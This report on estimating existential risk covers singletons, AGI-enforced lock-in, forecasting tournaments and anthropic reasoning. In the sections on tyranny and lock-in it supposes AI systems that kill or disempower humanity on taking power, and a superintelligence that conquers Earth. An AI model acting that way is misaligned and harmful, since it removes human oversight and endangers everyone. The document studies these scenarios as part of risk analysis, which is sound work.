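In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have kept the method secret for long, or removed all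 the glass and metal from the world.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
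- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Changing people's motives would help little against a weapon as easy to make as the one in Bostrom's example. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, halving the number of willing people prevents devastation in only about 6 per cent of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten.

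He concludes that a general defence needs extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He imagines policing through a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governance between states is needed where they have strong incentives to strike first, or where a state refuses to police its citizens.

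A singleton is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this defence. A world government that kept the peace between countries but didn't monitor its citizens would still be exposed to the glass-and-metal bomb. Bostrom asks only for institutions that can resolve disputes that would otherwise devastate civilisation. Independent states could conceivably create these while keeping control of their own taxes and borders, which would not meet his definition of a singleton. He also observes that strong states have fought the bloodiest wars, so better control within states without better governance between them could be more dangerous than having neither.

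Bostrom argues that states may not have time to build the defences if they wait until a black ball appears, because international agreements can take decades, while a discovery could be misused within days. During the Cold War both sides knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Intrusive policing could also radicalise people, and so increase the number who want to do harm. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

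Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't infer an extinction hazard from it. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. If, hypothetically, such events had a 50 per cent chance of happening each century, and 1 in 100 of them killed everyone, they would add only 0.5 percentage points to the extinction hazard. In that case, a singleton that prevented them would save an enormous number of lives but hardly change the chance of survival.

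### Failure with no outside correction

In a world of several powers, a state that adopts a ruinous policy may lose ground to its competitors, and its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour. Bostrom points out that none of these remedies would rescue a singleton that went bad. A good singleton might preserve different societies within itself, but it could later stop doing so.

Whether one authority is safer than ten depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads. Suppose any authority has a 5 per cent chance each century of making a fatal mistake, and ten powers would make their mistakes independently.

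| Effect of a mistake | Chance of extinction per century with ten powers | With a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Kills only the people under that authority | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Kills everyone on Earth | 40% | 5% |

Famine caused by a bad economic policy belongs in the first row, and an engineered pandemic that escapes from a laboratory belongs in the second. A singleton therefore reduces the danger from mistakes that spread but increases the danger from mistakes that would otherwise stay local. The ten powers would copy one another's technologies and policies, so they would not be fully independent, and the first row exaggerates their advantage. The second row assumes that a singleton is no more likely to make a fatal mistake than any one of the ten powers. That could be wrong in either direction, because a singleton doesn't have to rush to keep up with rivals but can't learn from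 their failures.

### The risk of creating one

The danger of a war over the creation of a singleton arises only once, and it has to be weighed against a lower hazard in every later century. If the horizon is long enough, this comparison can justify almost any initial risk. Suppose the hazard per century is one in six without a singleton and 1 per cent with one. Someone who cares only about lasting a thousand years should then accept up to an 82 per cent chance that the attempt kills everyone, because the chance of survival would still be (1 − 0.82) × 0.90, or 16 per cent, about the same as without a singleton.

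The result depends on assuming that the only alternative is a thousand years at a one-in-six risk per century. If humanity could wait a century and then form the same singleton peacefully, its chance of lasting the thousand years would be 5/6 × 0.99^9, or 76 per cent. The highest acceptable risk of a fatal attempt would then fall from 82 to 16 per cent. Any argument for using force is therefore suspect if it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky in some situations.

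### Tyranny and AI systems that don't need people

A lasting tyranny could give humanity an excellent chance of survival and still be an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The essay argues that such a regime might not need much surveillance if it could design its citizens to approve of it. If an estimator reports a 90 per cent chance of survival under a singleton and nothing else, readers can't tell how much of that 90 per cent consists of tyrannies like this.

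Human rulers have usually needed farmers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives even a brutal government some reason to keep most people alive. An AI system that ran its own factories and power stations would not have that reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of singletons are AI systems that kill everyone on taking power, and that under the rest humanity has a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century. Humanity would then have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years under one of the less dangerous singletons, and a 68 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.90) across all singletons. Forethought thinks an AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Someone who counts AI systems as humanity's descendants would therefore put the overall chance at 90 per cent.

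### Whether a singleton could last

The 90 per cent figure also assumes that the singleton lasts the full thousand years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of breaking up each century, after which the hazard returned to one in six, humanity's chance of surviving the thousand years would fall to 72 per cent. Over a million years, such a singleton would almost certainly break up. No human government has lasted for even a small part of that time, so the long-run benefit of a singleton depends on whether something could make it far more stable.

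Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Ordinary institutions drift because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules.

Forethought describes how a dominant power could prevent this:

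1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building every military and police robot to obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the versions in use, which learn and change as they work, still have the same goals.

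The third step explains why the expected lifetimes are so long. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, and the institution replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, so the chance of this happening within a million years is about 1 in 10^14. However, copying doesn't protect against a fault in the original, or against an enemy who can find every copy.

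One objection is that almost nothing people have tried to make permanent has stayed the same. Forethought replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but still comes to rest. Mortality, children who don't share their parents' values, new inventions and foreign rivals have all driven change, and each could end. This shows only that change could stop. The whole argument also depends on developers being able to give an AGI a chosen goal and verify that it has kept it. If they can't, the singleton may still be stable but pursue a goal that nobody chose.

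In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this century could shape the very long run. He called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report behind it. The paper by Finnveden and colleagues later supplied a more detailed argument, but it addressed whether lock-in is feasible rather than how likely it is.

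In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes how a short period of rule might turn into a very long one. The leaders of a world government that is secure for a short time could use that time to secure a longer period, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. This is the same finite-sum condition, applied to the government's survival instead of humanity's. If the chance of overthrow were 20 per cent in the first period and halved in every later one, the government would have a 65 per cent chance of never falling. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent in every period, the government would certainly fall in the end.

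Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, because an unchanging constitution could contain a rule that becomes fatal in circumstances its founders didn't foresee, such as a ban on a technology that people need to stop an epidemic. For the hazard to keep falling, the institution must preserve its commitment to safety while changing its methods, and it must be able to tell the two apart.

### The time of perils

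Many people who think the current risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they have the wisdom to control it, and that those which learn to set limits pass safely through this "time of perils". In the version that Thorstad examines, the danger lasts for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, becomes very small. He is mainly interested in how persistent risk affects the value of preventing a catastrophe, but his model can also give the chance of survival. The table assumes a hazard of one in six during the time of perils.

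| Hazard per century afterwards | Survive a million years, after two perilous centuries | Survive a million years, after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost nil | Almost nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 69% | 16% |

The perilous period must be short, and the risk after it must be extremely low. A fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the risk by a factor of nearly 1,700, and Thorstad doubts that any of the mechanisms he examines could reduce it that much. He points out that if new technology is why risk is high today, even more powerful technology might raise it further.

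Thorstad first considers growing wisdom, including the hope that humanity will become more patient and more united. Of these, unity is the closest to a singleton. A government of everyone would protect twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population. Thorstad treats this as the best case and infers that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Only India and China are that large, and the factor would be higher for smaller countries, about 25 for the United States. A twentyfold reduction would lower the risk from one in six per century to about 0.8 per cent. Humanity would then have a 92 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

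This calculation covers only how much a united government would care about the risk, but a singleton could also reduce the risk by ending rivalry between states. Two nuclear powers may each care a great deal about avoiding a war and keep their missiles only because the other does. A single authority over both could dismantle all the missiles without caring any more about the risk than they do now. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, because it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. His doubts therefore don't refute the case for a singleton, but nobody has shown that a singleton would reduce the hazard by a factor of 1,700.

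He thinks an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner is among the best arguments for the hypothesis. In this model, the hazard at any time is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β are constants. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense for them to move workers and research into safety. If ε and β both equal one, and each century consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, the hazard halves every century, as in the last row of the first table. If both only double, the hazard stays the same. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast enough, but hadn't checked this.

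Thorstad makes several objections to this model. The dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth can also direct one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. In practice, countries benefit from each other's spending, so each spends too little. A singleton would remove this last problem because it would have no one else to rely on. It would do less about the other problems, although it could at least prevent rivals from using a deflection system as a weapon.

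Space settlement, the remaining mechanism, protects well against natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from these at only about one in ten thousand for the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth, or from a disease that its makers could carry there. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but people will need many millennia to build them. If humanity reached that stage, it might be safe without a singleton. If ten settlements each had an independent one-in-six chance of dying out in a century, and the survivors resettled any that were lost, all ten would die out in the same century only about once in 60 million centuries.

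### From long survival back to a singleton

If singletons are much safer than other worlds, then a civilisation that has lasted a long time probably had one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 per cent chance that a singleton exists at the start of a thousand-year period, that worlds with one face a hazard of 1 per cent a century, and that the rest face one in six. Both groups are counted from the same date, which avoids the timing error. Bayes' rule gives:

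P(singleton at the start | survival for 1,000 years) = (0.4 × 0.904) / (0.4 × 0.904 + 0.6 × 0.162) = 0.362 / 0.459 = 0.79

Survival therefore raises the probability of a singleton from 40 to 79 per cent. The average hazard among the surviving worlds also falls over the thousand years, from 10.4 to 4.3 per cent a century, although each world's hazard stays constant. The average falls because the dangerous worlds die out sooner, so safe worlds make up a growing share of the survivors. A forecaster who saw this fall might wrongly conclude that civilisations become wiser as they age.

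The inference weakens if some multipolar worlds are safe too. In the next table, a share of them have the same 1 per cent hazard as the singletons.

| Share of multipolar worlds that are safe | Probability of a singleton after 1,000 years | After a very long time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 87% |
| 25% | 63% | 73% |
| 50% | 53% | 57% |
| All | 40% | 40% |

After a very long time, only safe worlds remain, so the probability that a surviving world began with a singleton depends entirely on what share of safe worlds did. If even a tenth of multipolar worlds are safe, that probability cannot exceed 87 per cent, however long the world has survived. Anyone who wants to argue from long survival to a singleton should therefore spend most of their effort on whether several powers could live together safely.

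Humanity might survive without a singleton by living in independent settlements far apart, or under a treaty that AI systems enforce. Forethought suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to uphold a shared treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems and confirm their goals. Neither country would have to dominate the other. But if such a treaty covered the whole world and controlled enough of what states do, it might be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which includes shared codes that enforce themselves. Depending on how the estimator classifies worlds with such a treaty, the same beliefs about the future could put her in the first row of the table or the fourth.

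The result also applies only to a singleton that existed at the start. Suppose singletons have the 5 per cent chance of breaking up each century used earlier, and no new ones form. Then a world that has survived for a thousand years has a 75 per cent chance of having begun with a singleton, but only a 56 per cent chance of still having one.

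## Combining expert judgement, models and anthropic rules

Most of the probabilities in the worked examples so far are invented. Real estimates can come from historical data, models or other people's judgement, which often disagree. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. It rated each method on four criteria, including rigour (how well the method uses the limited evidence) and how well it handles uncertainty. The last column of the table below summarises what each method is good for.

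| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | A prior, where other evidence is scarce |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | Rough rates for hazards with some record |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Finding which failures would cause a disaster |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | The same, where one failure affects another |
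| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Pandemics, climate change and asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | A starting point for discussion |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | The range of expert opinion |
| Structured group elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Considered estimates with stated reasons |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Near-misses and other events that people survive |

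A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network adds conditional probabilities, so it can represent how one failure makes another more likely. The most rigorous methods were the hardest to carry out, and nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. In the review, 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

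Estimates can differ widely even when they come from the same model or argument. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure. Fouchier used the same simple model, and his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. Published figures from the doomsday argument range from a chance below 2.5 per cent that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance that it will die out within a century.

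Beard and colleagues particularly recommend structured elicitation. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary with their reasons, and everyone can then revise their answers. Careful questioning also helps. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, many denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then for the properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop it.

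### Estimates from forecasters

The largest structured attempt to elicit extinction forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100, while 29 AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent. For 2030, the medians were 0.0001 per cent for superforecasters and 0.02 per cent for AI experts.

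Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for a correct answer about extinction, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for good written reasons. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.088 per cent, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24 per cent. Better forecasters may see less danger, but the top fifth of experts was only five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasting together.

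*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the disagreement materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12 per cent, with no condition on the speed of progress. The two panels contain different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have changed their minds.

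An estimator also has to check what each survey means by "catastrophic". *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. These estimates are far higher than LEAP's 1 per cent by 2030 under rapid progress, but the Delphi study counted as catastrophic anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

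Hadshar's comparison includes a Metaculus forecast of 1.9 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, but forecasting platforms have the same payment problem as tournaments. Beard and colleagues note that Metaculus asks users to answer its general question on human extinction "in good faith", because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting it. They suggest markets on related events that people would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

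### Estimates from language models

In November 2026, Kauk (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

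Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, which makes their close agreement less impressive. Developers train language models in similar ways and on much of the same text, which may include the published results of this survey. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

If the errors of each pair of n equally reliable forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the forecasters' average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent forecasters. Adding more models would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ.

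More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7 per cent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13 per cent at the expensive end. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability and considers whether capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities. Newer models' estimates were also closer together. An increase in such information could explain this, but a growing overlap in training data could explain it equally well.

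| Respondents | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 241 language models | 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |

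### Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Individual estimates vary much more widely than the medians. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction in the next five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. One reason for the spread is that people often reach such estimates by multiplying several uncertain probabilities. If two people differ by a factor of three at each of six steps, always in the same direction, their final answers differ by a factor of 729.

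The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates that titotal quotes, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. The researchers then showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. People may have anchored on everyday percentages in the first case and on lottery-like odds in the second.

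Wanting to seem humble can also raise people's estimates. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5 per cent, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Deferring to well-known thinkers brings people's answers closer together without making them more accurate.

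Titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. This is reasonable for the survey of graduates, whose answers changed by a factor of 750,000. It is too strong for the tournament, where people wrote out their reasons and debated them for months, and the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of about eight. A gap of that size still gives an estimator some idea of the risk, unless both groups are wrong in the same way.

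### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

An estimator who wants one figure from several forecasts has to choose how to combine them. Five invented forecasts of the probability of extinction, 0.001, 0.1, 2, 5 and 50 per cent, have a mean of 11 per cent and a median of 2 per cent. Their geometric mean of odds gives 0.64 per cent. To calculate it, the estimator converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

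| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 50% | 11% | 2% | 0.64% |
| Lowest forecast cut to one in a billion | 11% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Highest forecast raised to 90% | 19% | 2% | 0.98% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely low ones. If the estimator thinks exactly one of the five forecasters has the right model and she can't tell which, the mean is correct, because it gives five equally likely models equal weight. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are interpreting the same evidence and are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low, because those errors tend to cancel when she multiplies the odds. The median also suits that case and is less sensitive to one careless answer.

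A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* avoided this by replacing every answer of 0 per cent with 1 per cent. As a result, someone who answered 0 per cent was counted as more worried than someone who answered 0.1 per cent.

Beard and colleagues warn that combining a group's median probability for the arrival of superintelligence with its median for extinction given superintelligence may not give the group's median for extinction. For example, three people might put the arrival of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and extinction given its arrival at 10, 20 and 5 per cent. The medians are 50 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 5 per cent. But the three people's own products are 9, 10 and 0.5 per cent, with a median of 9. To estimate survival and singletons together, it is safer to have each person fill in the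 whole two-by-two table and then take the mean of each cell, because the means still add up to one and the medians may not.

### Uncertainty about anthropic rules

It is harder to justify averaging the results of different anthropic rules. In the earlier example, the short future had a prior probability of 5 per cent. It rose to 98 per cent under SSA with all humans in the reference class and stayed at 5 per cent under SIA. If the estimator has 30 per cent credence in SSA and 70 per cent in SIA, the mixture is:

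0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.329, or about 33 per cent

The argument for mixing is that she doesn't know the correct response to her evidence. If she thinks the correct response is 98 per cent with probability 0.3 and 5 per cent with probability 0.7, then answering 33 per cent minimises her expected squared error. But supporters of both rules would say that 33 per cent is wrong. No observation can settle which rule is correct, so she has little basis for choosing weights of 30 and 70 per cent over, say, 60 and 40. If neither rule has any authority, there may be no correct response for her to be uncertain about.

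The result also depends on when she mixes the two rules. She might instead assign their weights before considering her birth rank, then update them as if SSA and SIA were rival scientific theories. Under SIA she would have expected the long future, in which a rank as low as hers is very improbable, so learning her rank would favour SSA by 48 to 1. Her credence in SSA would rise to 95 per cent and the probability of the short future to 94 per cent. A supporter of SIA would object that this calculation ignores the evidence her existence provides about the two rules, but the strength of that evidence depends on which rule she uses to measure it. Keeping the weights fixed and averaging the final results avoids this problem only by stipulation.

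SSA also gives different results for different reference classes. If she divides the 30 per cent weight she gives SSA equally among the three classes considered earlier, which gave 98, 34 and 5 per cent, her combined estimate falls from 33 to 17 per cent.

She has to use the same weights for every problem. If she gives SIA 70 per cent credence to weaken the doomsday argument, she must also accept most of the increase it implies in the probability of a late Great Filter. In the example with two invented worlds, SIA raised that probability from 1 to 99 per cent. Even if SSA left it at 1 per cent, the weighted average would be about 70 per cent.

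The alternative is to report the result under each rule, with the prior and the reference class, so that readers can apply their own weights. The report can add that the short future becomes more likely than not once the credence in SSA passes about 48 per cent. Reporting the results separately is usually better than giving only the mixture, because 33 per cent could also come from moderate evidence that both rules interpret the same way. If somebody needs one figure, the estimator can give the mixture alongside the separate results.

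### Counting evidence once

Before combining these figures, the estimator should check whether one of them already includes another. Beard and colleagues think that Bostrom's judgement of existential risk started from a prior based on abstract arguments, so applying the doomsday argument to his figure might count the same evidence twice. For example, if birth rank multiplies the odds of a short future by ten, a prior of 1 per cent becomes 9 per cent, but applying the factor again by mistake gives 50 per cent.

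Averaging the language models' answers with those of the AI researchers also counts some evidence twice if the models' answers are partly based on the researchers'. Treating ten experts as ten independent sources has the same problem when nine of them took their estimates from the first.

### The chance that the model is wrong

A model's output is the probability of extinction *if the model is right*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the output is tiny. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

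P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Titotal, the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years follow a power law, in which the chance of a given death toll falls as a fixed power of its size. Extending the curve to the whole of humanity gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. Titotal warns against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover only three powers of ten and the extrapolation covers another seven. The slope of the curve also changed considerably over the period.

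Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the power law fails at that scale, and that if it does fail, the probability of extinction is one in a million. The total probability is then 0.9 × 3 in a billion plus 0.1 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in 10 million. This is 34 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A more precise curve would therefore barely improve the estimate.

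Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent risk, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then 29.5 per cent. Whether this allowance raises or lowers the estimate, the estimator needs a figure for the risk if the model is wrong, and that figure has to come from another method.

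### Coherence between estimates

The tournament's figures illustrate how to test whether estimates are consistent. Among superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, rising to 1 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The first figure must be at least the second multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070, so anyone who accepts both must give AGI by that date a probability of at most 22.5 per cent.

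Many people would now give it a higher probability. Growiec and Prettner cite a median Metaculus forecast from April 2026 that AI able to do all economically valuable work will arrive in 2032. An estimator who agrees must think such AI is at least 50 per cent likely to arrive by 2070. If she keeps the 1 per cent, she must raise the total to at least 0.5 per cent.

An estimator can also add up the causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38 per cent from AI, 0.074 per cent from nuclear weapons, 0.012 per cent from disease and 0.004 per cent from natural causes other than disease. These sum to 0.47 per cent, but the same group's median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. The difference might represent causes that the questions didn't name, or it might be an effect of using medians. An estimator who adopts all five figures should decide which explanation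 she accepts, because otherwise about half of her total risk has no identified cause.

### Reporting a range

The evidence for and against human survival may not be enough to justify a single figure. Beard and colleagues describe a method in which each piece of evidence supports an "imprecise probability". For example, human adaptability might support a 30 per cent probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10 per cent probability that it does not. The remaining 60 per cent is uncommitted, so the evidence is compatible with any probability of survival from 30 to 90 per cent.

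The estimator can carry an input's range through the two-by-two table to see how much it affects overall survival. Overall survival in that table hardly depended on the probability of a singleton, so a wide range for that input matters little. But if survival without a singleton could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, with the other two inputs fixed, overall survival could range from 0.56 to 0.86, and a single figure would be seriously misleading.

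Multiplying the factors' lower limits together, and then their upper limits, usually gives too wide a range. If three independent factors each have a 5 per cent chance of falling below their lower limits, all three will do so in only 1 in 8,000 cases. The calculation should use the factors' whole distributions and account for any correlations between them.

Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely an outcome is and another for how confident its authors are. For extinction from AI by 2100, an estimator could report the tournament medians of 0.38 and 3 per cent and say that she has low confidence in both, because individual answers differed far more than the two medians did and nobody has a track record of forecasting such events.

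## How anthropic assumptions change the stakes of a decision

To decide how much effort to put into survival, an estimator might multiply the chance of survival by the average value of the future. But that average depends on how probable she thinks the largest futures are, and anthropic rules shift probability between large futures and small ones. In the example of a short future with 200 billion births and a long one with 200 trillion, the priors are 5 and 95 per cent. The choice of rule doesn't affect the chance of reaching 2200 in this example, but it changes the expected number of lives. Under SIA, the long future keeps its probability of 95 per cent and contributes 190 trillion expected lives. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, its probability falls to 1.86 per cent and it contributes 3.7 trillion.

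The gap widens as the long future grows:

| Births in the long future | Expected lives it contributes under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| 200 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 190 trillion |
| 200 quadrillion | 3.8 trillion | 190 quadrillion |

Under SSA, making an already enormous future larger lowers its probability almost in proportion, so with these priors its contribution cannot exceed 3.8 trillion. Under SIA there is no such limit.

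These numbers matter to strong longtermism, the view that influencing the very long run is the most important moral priority of our time. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SSA, SIA and simulation arguments all challenge the assumption behind it, that we live near the start of a civilisation that will one day fill the accessible universe. He prefers SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument against this assumption. But in Olson and Ord's model, SIA also lowers the chance that humanity will spread across galaxies, which the largest futures require.

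### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that choosing between SSA and SIA would not settle what to do. He uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they make her forget waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

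On waking, Beauty gives tails a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA. She also knows that if the coin landed tails, she will face the same choice twice and decide the same way both times. If she uses SIA and also counts both purchases, she allows for the second awakening twice and will pay up to 80p for a coupon. At that price she loses 80p on heads and gains only 40p in total on tails, an average loss of 20p.

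Anthropic decision theory avoids this by not using an anthropic probability at all:

1. List the possible worlds, with the probabilities an outsider would give them without learning anything from her own existence.
2. Work out which agents in each world will make the same choice.
3. Calculate what each policy would achieve, by the agent's own values, if all of them followed it, and choose the best.

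On Sunday, Beauty knows that buying at price x will gain her 2(1 − x) on tails and lose her x on heads. If she cares about the total, her average gain is 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below 67p. She would want to bind her later selves to this policy, and Armstrong assumes that a consistent agent can do so. Humanity had no chance to plan before its situation arose, so he also has to assume that how a problem arose makes no difference if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same.

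Beauty's best policy also depends on whose welfare she cares about. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian divides that total by the number of people. In the table, Beauty's two awakenings count as two people.

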